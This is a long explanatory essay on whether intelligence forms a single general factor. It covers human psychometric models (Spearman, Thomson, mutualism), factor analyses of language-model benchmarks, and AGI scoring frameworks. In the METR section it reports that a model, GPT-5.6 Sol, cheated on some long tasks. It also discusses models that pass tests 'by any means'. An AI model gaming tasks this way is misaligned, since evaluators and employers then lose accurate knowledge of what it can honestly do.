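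It also isn't clear what the tests with high loadings have in common. *More than just 1 g* points out that the single tests that best measure *g* tend to be tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. But when psychologists group the tests into broad abilities, the ability closest to *g* is reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

These results still depend on a choice of tasks, because psychologists decide what counts as a mental test. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they thought it wasn't directly relevant to cognitive ability. None of their 42 tests measured how well someone could comfort a child or win an argument. The evidence for a single *g* is strong for the kinds of tasks psychologists put in intelligence tests, but tests of other useful mental skills might rank people differently.

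### Thomson's many small abilities

Godfrey Thomson accepted that test scores correlate but denied that this requires a general ability. He supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. A bond could be a piece of information or a little habit of thought.

Suppose there are *N* bonds, each equally important. Test 1 uses a fraction p₁ of them and test 2 a fraction p₂, so on average they share p₁p₂*N* bonds. The correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each test uses:

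r₁₂ = p₁p₂*N* / √(p₁*N* × p₂*N*) = √(p₁p₂).

If three tests use fractions of 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64, their correlations are 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. Spearman's method then gives the first test a loading of √(0.42 × 0.48 ÷ 0.56) = 0.6, the square root of 0.36. The other loadings are 0.7 and 0.8. A single factor fits these correlations exactly, although we built the scores without any general ability.

Adding a fourth test makes the fit more impressive. If it uses a quarter of the bonds, it correlates with the others at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Under Spearman's theory, the products 0.42 × 0.40, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.56 × 0.30 must be equal, and all three are 0.168. Yet all four tests use only about 2.8% of the bonds in common.

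The products are equal only on average, because chance affects which bonds two tests share. Thomson worked through an imaginary mind with six bonds and found that the differences between the products averaged zero but had a standard deviation of 0.20. With more bonds, the differences shrink. He concluded that a single factor shows that the mind "has hardly any structure", since any elements can combine for any task. On his view, separate faculties would show up as exceptions to the pattern.

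A set of cognitive tools can produce *g*, but only if the tools have overlapping uses. If each tool helped with just one test, the tests would share no tools and their scores would not correlate. Someone who thinks intelligence is only a set of tools can accept *g*, but has to give up the idea that nearly all the tools are narrow.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson merely restated Spearman's theory. Because any bond could contribute to any test, Tredoux regards each bond as a small piece of general ability and Thomson's √p as another name for a test's loading. Tredoux is right about the algebra, but Thomson's model has no single cause, such as a faster brain, that raises all the scores at once, and whether such a cause exists matters to anyone looking for the source of *g*.

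Spearman objected that if everyone had a random selection from a huge number of bonds, people would have nearly the same total, just as people who each toss a coin ten thousand times get nearly the same number of heads. Thomson answered that some people have more bonds than others because of heredity or education. This explains how people can differ greatly, but it weakens Thomson's case, because if some people tend to have more bonds of every kind, the bonds are no longer independent, and that tendency is itself close to a general ability.

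Even if Thomson was right, *g* could still be real and useful. *p, a statistical myth* points out that if *g* were a myth because it arises from many separate parts, the pressure of a gas would be a myth too. Pressure comes from the separate movements of many molecules, but engineers can measure it and use it to predict the force on a piston. Similarly, *g* could be a rough total of someone's bonds. The factors of two broad batteries would then agree closely, because each battery would sample nearly all the bonds. The results of Johnson and colleagues therefore fit Thomson's account as well as Spearman's.

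### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, children who reason well can work out what new words mean, and knowing more words helps them follow more explanations.

We can see how this works in a simplified version with two abilities. Let K₁ and K₂ be the levels that they would reach separately, and let *m* be the amount of help that each gives the other. They end up at

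x₁ = K₁ + *m*x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + *m*x₁.

If *m* is 0.25, a girl who would have reached 60 in vocabulary and 40 in reasoning reaches about 75 and 59. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and vary equally from child to child, the final levels correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or 0.47, which is about the average correlation between people's scores on different tests.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than one in which *g* drives both abilities. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* repeated the comparison with young children tested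 three times, and the *g* model again fitted worst.

These studies followed only two abilities and did not change either experimentally. A good school might improve a child's vocabulary first and reasoning later, which would look like vocabulary improving reasoning.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, it combines general executive processes with processes specific to one domain. Executive processes include controlling attention and keeping information in mind. Many different tests require them, so a person who is weak at them will tend to lose marks on all of those tests, even with good verbal or spatial skills.

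In process overlap theory, *g* is a result of people's test performance rather than its cause. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* calls such a variable "formative", and calls a variable "reflective" if it stands for a real attribute that causes the scores. A cost-of-living index is formative because it rises when rent and bread become more expensive but doesn't make them more expensive.

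### What could tell the explanations apart

*Measuring mental capacity* shows that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe the workings of the brain very differently. Correlations between test scores therefore can't show which model is right.

One could also look at the pattern of people's scores in more detail. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) notes that when there are fewer factors than tests, only some combinations of expected scores are possible. With one factor and three tests, for example, people's expected scores lie along a line in three-dimensional space. Thomson's model has no such limit if there are more abilities than tests. To check this, one would have to separate expected scores from chance errors, perhaps by testing the same people many times. The results would also be hard to interpret if people have lasting skills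 specific to each test, because these would spread the scores out too.

Very simple tasks may be more informative. On Thomson's account, a task that needs few bonds should have a low loading, but pitch had a loading of 0.67 in Spearman's data. Telling notes apart would therefore need about 45% of the bonds, which seems a lot. Eysenck (1987) thought the theory was hard to reconcile with findings on reaction times and electrical responses in the brain. Thomson's answer to objections of this sort was that tests may draw on one region of the mind instead of all of it. This makes high loadings easier to explain but the theory harder to refute.

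Training experiments could separate the theories better. Suppose a group of children learns many new words and nothing else. On Thomson's theory, their scores should improve only on tests that use the same bonds. On the mutualism theory, their reasoning should improve later as well. If *g* is a separate trait that vocabulary doesn't affect, their reasoning shouldn't change.

The strength of *g* can vary between populations. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compared Austrians tested in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that IQ scores rose while the correlations between the tests weakened. Thomson noticed that it usually takes more factors to explain adults' scores than children's, and he thought education and work were the likely reason. If people become more specialized, comparisons between them will depend more on the choice of tasks.

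### A general factor in language models

Benchmarks let researchers do the same analysis on AI models. In one of the first studies, Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation was 0.56. But Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension, and language modelling (the ability to predict text).

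Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used many more models. They took 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed those too similar to others, which left 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and health. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

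Ilić and Gignac had planned to use a statistical model with four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but it gave impossible results. After exploring the data, they settled on a model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. So the general factor is clear, but the rest of the structure needs checking on new data.

They also suggest two reasons the factor was stronger in models than in people. Many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so chance had little effect on the scores. When they looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a human intelligence test, with no spatial problems. This similarity would raise the correlations, but the verbal parts of the Wechsler scale are also similar to one another and correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

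Work from 2026 mostly finds one large factor:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance in a dataset called WILD, though a statistical check allowed for up to three.
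- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied principal component analysis to 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%.

The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because the method gives high percentages when there are few tests and because four of the five benchmarks covered mathematics, science or programming. The second component separated school arithmetic and programming from harder mathematics and science questions.

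*DEPART* (2026), which tested models in many languages, found by contrast that models strong on one of its reasoning benchmarks were not reliably strong on the others, which covered mathematics, common sense, and working out what a word such as "it" refers to. A general factor in one collection of benchmarks therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular group of skills will be correlated.

### Epoch's index and the "Claudiness" of Claude

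The research organization Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single score, as it explains in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. The expected score is an S-shaped curve, which we can write as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D))),

where *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.2, a model at 140 should score 50% and a model at 150 should score 88%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so Epoch AI can compare a new model with one from years ago whose benchmarks have since become too easy.

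Such an index makes sense only if different benchmarks rank models in roughly the same way. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to check for anything the index misses. The analysis includes benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores using those of similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark. The second is about as large as the components that can appear in random data, so it may be partly noise.

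The second component gives positive weight to office tasks, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while GPT-5 is among the five lowest. This seems to match the companies' priorities, since Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software and carry out long tasks.

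Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at all kinds of tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores.

"Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming didn't make Claude equally good at advanced mathematics. A better test would be to check whether models with a high general score also do well at an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model.

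Developers can also run experiments on models that nobody could run on people. They can train one copy of a model only on chess and another only on law, then compare both with the original on hundreds of other tasks. If most scores rose in both copies, that would support the deep explanation much more strongly than another table of correlations would.

### Differences within a group

A general factor, or *g*, describes how the members of a group differ, so we can't find it by examining one agent. If everyone had identical minds, there would be no *g*, however clever they all were. *Binet’s Error* argues that differences between people of the same age and changes in one person over time depend on different mechanisms. A ten-year-old may therefore have improved at puzzles since she was six for one reason and outperform her classmates for another.

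This doesn't matter much if we only want to rank the members of the group, because that requires only the differences between them. But the ranking may not extend to other kinds of agent. A chess program can beat everyone in a school at chess and fail every other test they take, so we can't use *g* to compare it with them.

Another objection is that language models are not independent of one another. Many of the 591 were modified versions of a few original models, and most had learned from similar text by similar methods. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with looser rules for removing similar models, which left 1,599 and 2,415 models, and got nearly the same results. This suggests that their original rule didn't create the factor, but it doesn't show how models trained in a completely different way would behave.

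The common cause might also be scale. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73, and each correlates with size at 0.54. Among models of the same size, the tests would still correlate at (0.73 − 0.54²) ÷ (1 − 0.54²) = 0.62, so the number of parameters is unlikely to explain most of the factor. The amount and quality of training data might explain more, and both have increased over time.

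Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives a related warning, that models released years apart will differ on almost any task. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Model | Coding | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older model P | 20 | 30 |
| Older model Q | 30 | 20 |
| Newer model R | 70 | 80 |
| Newer model S | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, the two skills correlate at 0.92, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. Both newer models beat both older ones at both skills, but within each generation the model that is better at coding is worse at translation, so whether R or S ranks higher depends on how the tasks are weighted. A strong general factor among models from many years may therefore be of little use for ranking this year's best models.

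Comparing people with models is harder still, because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for models. No single number can describe the difficulty of such benchmarks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human test-takers to Epoch AI's scale, but describes using one axis for both as "arguably quite objectionable". It therefore also tries a version with four separate skills, though ranking people against models may again require weighting the tasks.

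## Lists of human abilities and single benchmarks

Researchers who compare machines with people can avoid some of these difficulties by saying in advance which tasks count. Some list human abilities and give each a weight. Others use a single set of problems from one field, such as mathematics or programming. These measures aren't meant to be independent of the tasks chosen, but people still use the scores to judge what a system could do on other tasks.

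### Ten abilities at 10% each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that thinks at least as well as a well-educated adult, across at least as wide a range of subjects. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human cognition, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to results from many collections of mental tests. The model puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

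| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability has narrower parts that earn separate points. A tester might check memory storage by showing the system a film and asking a week later what the main conflict was. In a test of adaptation, which is part of reasoning, the system must sort cards by an unstated rule, with feedback only on whether each choice was right.

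Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so testers can write new questions that companies have not already trained their models on. But two careful testers may give the same model different scores.

GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and on every narrower part, so no change of weights on this list could put GPT-4 ahead. But the total scores depend heavily on the weights. GPT-5 would score 100% if only reading and mathematics counted, and 0% if only the storage of memories counted.

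Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. But the narrower parts have unequal weights. Correct English usage, which includes spelling and punctuation, and a natural-sounding voice are worth 3 points each. Planning and adaptation are worth 1 point each, so a model would gain three times as much from learning to proofread perfectly as from learning to plan.

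A score of 100% is also higher than most well-educated adults would reach. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, a higher standard than having a college degree.

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was a year old by then. Newer models would probably do better. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, while GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. But even full marks for adaptation would raise the total by only one point.

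### One weakness under several headings

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, examine where GPT-5 lost its points. (Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.) They suspect that many of its apparent reasoning failures were errors in visual perception. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of each puzzle than when given the picture. Models also did much worse on ARC puzzles after an engineer enlarged the grids, although the logic was unchanged.

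If they are right, GPT-5 lost points for the same weakness more than once. It missed 6 of the 10 points for visual processing, 3 of the 4 for visual working memory, and 2 of the 4 for induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples). Poor sight could therefore account for up to 11 of its 43 missing points.

Nearly everyone who takes a Raven's test can see the shapes clearly, so a low score usually means that the person didn't find the pattern. A machine's low score may instead mean that it misread the shapes. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is based on differences among people, so its divisions may not suit a machine that reasons well but processes images poorly.

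Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering can fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but that storing new memories needs a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to the piece saying that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### An average can hide a zero

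Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90% while being unable to store memories, which they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

Another response is to combine the scores differently. The ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. The *geometric mean* of ten scores, which is the tenth root of their product, allows this much less, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. The *harmonic mean*, which is ten divided by the sum of 1/score, is stricter still. Three invented agents show how the choice can change the order:

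| Agent's ten scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine at 60, one at 0 | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 60, one at 10 | 55 | 50.2 | 40 |
| All ten at 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The first agent scores higher than the third on the average but lower on the geometric mean. The second agent scores higher than the third on both measures but lower on the harmonic mean. All ten abilities have equal weight in each calculation, so the weights alone don't determine which agent ranks first.

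Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes using the whole family of means to which these three belong:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores. The formula gives the ordinary average when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M_p over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This takes GPT-5 from 58% (a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

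These figures depend heavily on how Fourati treats a zero. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces the zero with a millionth of the full score. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31%, and a billionth would give about 8%, though no test could distinguish between these three amounts of memory.

The geometric mean also rises sharply when a score of zero improves even slightly. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 1% and nothing else changed, Fourati's 16% would become 39%, while the ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a percentage point.

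The score also depends on how the list divides abilities. Psychologists using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model long treated the storage and retrieval of memories as one broad ability, and separated them only later. If we combine them again, GPT-5's 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval average 20%. The strict geometric mean then rises from 0% to about 54% across the nine remaining abilities, although GPT-5 hasn't changed. Dividing abilities further can lower a score. When Fourati applies a geometric mean to the narrower parts of each ability, GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from about 60% to nearly 0%.

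Fourati's main argument for a strict rule is that a weak ability limits what a system can do with its others. This is true of many tasks. A system that forgets yesterday's work will struggle with a month-long project, however well it reasons. But the argument doesn't apply equally to every ability on the list. A person born deaf who communicates in sign language might score 0 for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then make that person's general intelligence score 0 too.

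He also points out that his 24% for GPT-5 is close to its scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and that his 7% for GPT-4 is close to its 6% on another hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because a benchmark's designers could raise or lower every score by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

Near the top of the scale, the choice of averaging method hardly matters. A model that averages 95% across ten abilities can't score below 50% on any of them, since a single score of 45% would lower the average to 94.5% even if the rest were perfect. The most uneven model possible at that average, with nine scores of 100% and one of 50%, has a geometric mean of 93%. Khoja's threshold would therefore rule out amnesia without changing how the average is calculated.

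### DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives another list of ten abilities, without an overall score. One coauthor is Shane Legg, whose measure of universal intelligence was meant to apply to any agent, but the new framework compares machines only with humans.

Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several faculties at once. Unlike Hendrycks's list, this one has separate headings for attention and metacognition but not for mathematics or literacy. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately, since it depends partly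 on hardware.

Their method has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Testers keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group checks the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, instructions and tools to a representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.
3. For each faculty, report the percentage of those people whom the system outperforms.

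Burnell and colleagues say that earlier frameworks lacked solid comparisons with human performance. Their framework would compare systems with people who have taken the tests, rather than with an imagined well-educated adult. The framework is still a plan, and the profiles they published in March 2026 describe hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and are working with academic researchers to fill them.

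A profile avoids weighting one faculty against another, but testers still have to weight the tasks within each faculty, for example when they combine many memory tasks into one memory score. Burnell and colleagues suggest a simple average or a statistical model. With either method, the score depends on which memory tasks the testers include.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a profile. Burnell and colleagues say that a system has significant cognitive weaknesses if it is below the human median on one or more faculties, but this is also true of most people. If scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven will be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be. A system above the median on all ten would therefore have more even strengths than the great majority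 of the people it was compared with.

The two frameworks also treat tools differently. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for methods that let a model work around a weakness, such as searching the internet because it can't recall facts reliably. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They recognise that this makes the measured intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also undermine a test of memory, because a system that looks up a historical date has shown only that it can search. They would decide which tools to allow for each test, and give human participants the same ones.

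### Predicting success from a task's demands

Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, begin with the tasks, using 18 scales to describe what each question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of various subjects. A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on every scale, where 0 means the question makes no such demand. They rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks this way and used them to study 15 language models.

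A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time, estimated from how its success falls as the demand rises. Suppose model A reaches level 4 in logic and level 2 in chemistry, and model B reaches level 2 in logic and level 4 in chemistry. A should do better on a hard logic puzzle about seating plans, and B on a simple question about an obscure compound. We can make both predictions without deciding which model is more intelligent.

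The method also shows what a benchmark actually tests. A model may fail a question meant to test reasoning mainly because the question requires specialised knowledge. Someone who averages the results without noticing this will wrongly attribute the failure to poor reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the 18 ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. To judge this figure we need to know how often the models succeed, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting "right" is 80% accurate. The more useful result is that predictions from the ratings were better than those of programs that worked directly from the text of the question, especially on tasks and benchmarks not used in training.

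This is better evidence than a high total score that a model's abilities extend beyond the test, because the same few ratings help predict results on different kinds of tasks. But the ratings cover only what the 18 scales describe. If a new task requires something else, such as comforting a frightened patient, they may not show why a model fails.

### What a high score in mathematics shows

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 98%, according to OpenAI's figures in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

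The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. But corrections alone couldn't raise the score from 5% to 98%, so most of the improvement must be real.

GPT-5, released a month after Tier 4, got full marks for mathematics from Hendrycks and colleagues, whose tasks cover what a well-educated adult might know, up to calculus. It already had the maximum 10 points for the subject, so Astra could not score higher, even though scores on Tier 4 rose from almost zero to almost full marks between the two models. The results differ because the two measures use different tasks to test mathematics.

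Astra's score is strong evidence that it can solve very hard problems that have a definite answer. It is also some evidence of ability in other fields, since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But the test supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure how well a model chooses questions worth asking.

### Faulty tests of programming

SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, runs tests to check whether each repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

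The audit found faulty tests in about 82 of the 500 problems. A programmer who repaired all 500 correctly would score only about 84% if the repairs failed every one of those tests. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a model might pass a faulty test by reproducing the repair that the test's author expected. Faulty tests make scores too low and prior training on the problems makes them too high, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for both.

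A good score still shows that a model can do some useful programming, because it had to produce code that ran. But a difference of a few points between two models could come from what they remember or how closely their style matches the tests, so it would be risky to conclude that one is the better programmer, let alone the more intelligent system.

### Three answers from one set of runs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on long tasks, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the number of hours it takes a skilled human. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%.

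In June 2026 METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures differ because the model had cheated on some tasks, and the estimate is lower if METR counts those attempts as failures than if it counts them as successes.

The estimate can move so far because METR has few very long tasks. Changing the results on a handful of them can shift the point where the curve crosses 50% well beyond the longest task anyone tried. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and only the lowest of the three estimates is within that limit.

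A task includes a standard of success, so "make the tests pass by any means" and "solve the problem honestly" are different tasks even when the instructions are identical. GPT-5.6 Sol may be much better at the first than the second. An employer who wants working software should look at the score with cheating counted as failure, while someone worried about models that exploit loopholes would want to know how often the model cheated and how well.

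Time horizons also come mostly from software tasks, and the hours measure how long those tasks take a person. A model with a horizon of 11 hours can complete about half of the programming tasks that would take a skilled person that long. This doesn't imply that the model could do other kinds of work, such as childcare, for 11 hours.

### Who chooses the list

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025) that choosing what AGI should do is a social and political matter as well as a technical one, though people often present it as only technical. Choosing which abilities belong in the definition means deciding which are worth having. They want researchers to pursue more specific goals and more people to have a say in choosing them.

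These lists leave out abilities that some people value. Hendrycks and colleagues omit bodily skills, and they acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and to particular cultures. People in a Kenyan village that prizes a child's knowledge of herbal medicine would write a different list. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which excludes most of what an unpaid carer does for an elderly parent. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

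The choice affects what people conclude about real systems, even if they agree about every test result. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that two organisations then reached different verdicts. The research firm Forrester looked at learning, collaboration and tool-building, and classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI, though its analysts admitted that the model learned only within a session and collaborated unreliably. The AGI Society concluded that the published evidence wasn't enough to show that Astra had reached AGI.

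The best reply to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues is that a standard can be useful without being universal. The people who designed the driving test chose skills they think matter on the road, and they could have given more weight to parking or night driving. Whether a particular driver passed is still a fact, and an insurance company can check whether drivers who passed have fewer accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise state which abilities they count and how much weight each gets, so a critic can change the weights and calculate a new total.

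This reply works only as long as people remember which list they are using. Others can check the claim that GPT-5 scored 57% on ten equally weighted human abilities. Saying that GPT-5 is "57% of the way to general intelligence" makes the score sound like a measurement of distance, but the number would change if memory were counted as one ability instead of two. Burnell and colleagues reduce this risk by publishing a profile, and they accept that the link between each faculty and success at real work still needs testing.

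A list of human abilities also leaves out abilities that only machines have, and no choice of weights can fix this. Burnell and colleagues mention that some machines can perceive their surroundings by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. People can't do this, so a robot that acquired the ability would score no higher unless it also got better at something people do.

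## Whether intelligence needs a single scale to be a coherent idea

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that because intelligence has more than one dimension, "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". Machines already have many abilities that people lack, such as LiDAR, and he expects engineers to invent many more. If he is right, choosing better weights for combining the dimensions into one score won't help, because there is no overall level of intelligence to compare.

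### Kelly's argument

We can set out the argument in three steps:

1. Intelligence has many dimensions, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and memory.
2. No way of combining the dimensions into one number is better than all the others.
3. So "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

For the first step, Kelly asks us to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. Zoologists know of many differences in how these animals think, but have no measure that ranks all eight. Kelly says that a squirrel can remember for years exactly where it left several thousand acorns, and that no human could do this.

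He also compares the supposed ladder of intelligence to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Bacteria and humans have both had three billion years of successful reproduction, so neither is more evolved. This comparison supports him less than the squirrel does, because equally evolved animals can still differ on a single scale, as a cheetah and a tortoise do in speed.

His case for the second step is mostly that we lack good measures. He writes that nobody can say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and that for the same reason it will be hard to say which of two minds is smarter. In a later essay, The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he compares our knowledge of intelligence to chemistry before anyone had identified the elements. He had ChatGPT draw up a table of the elements of thought, which contains 49, and he expects that many are missing.

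Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion also needs the false premise that we can compare things with many dimensions only if there is one best way to combine the dimensions. Princeton CITP's blog post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* answers Kelly by comparing its writer with professional baseball players. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder dominates the writer, in the sense of being much better at all of these skills, and is therefore a better centre fielder however we weight them.

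A reader replied that we know which skills make up centre fielding but not which make up intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt any claim that a particular machine already beats us at everything, because the list of skills checked may be incomplete. But the claim still has a meaning, just as "every guest at the party is an adult" makes sense even if nobody has a guest list.

Kelly also predicts that machines will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". As evidence, he points out that two centuries of industry haven't produced one machine that beats an average person at every physical task. He may be right, but his prediction is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. To make it, he has to know what it would mean for one machine to do everything better than we do, and such a machine would clearly be smarter than humans.

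Kelly compares intelligences in his other essays too. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), he wrote that we call our intelligence general because it can solve more kinds of problems than the other minds we have met. In *three modes of cognition* (2026), he wrote that language models already greatly exceed humans at reasoning from knowledge, but still lack a good sense of the physical world and the ability to keep learning from their mistakes. If a later system exceeded us in all three, most people would call it smarter than us, and it's unclear why Kelly would consider that comparison meaningless.

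### Machines larger than a human

On 1 April 2017, about three weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published the parody *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. It gives seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a person. Most resemble arguments people make about intelligence.

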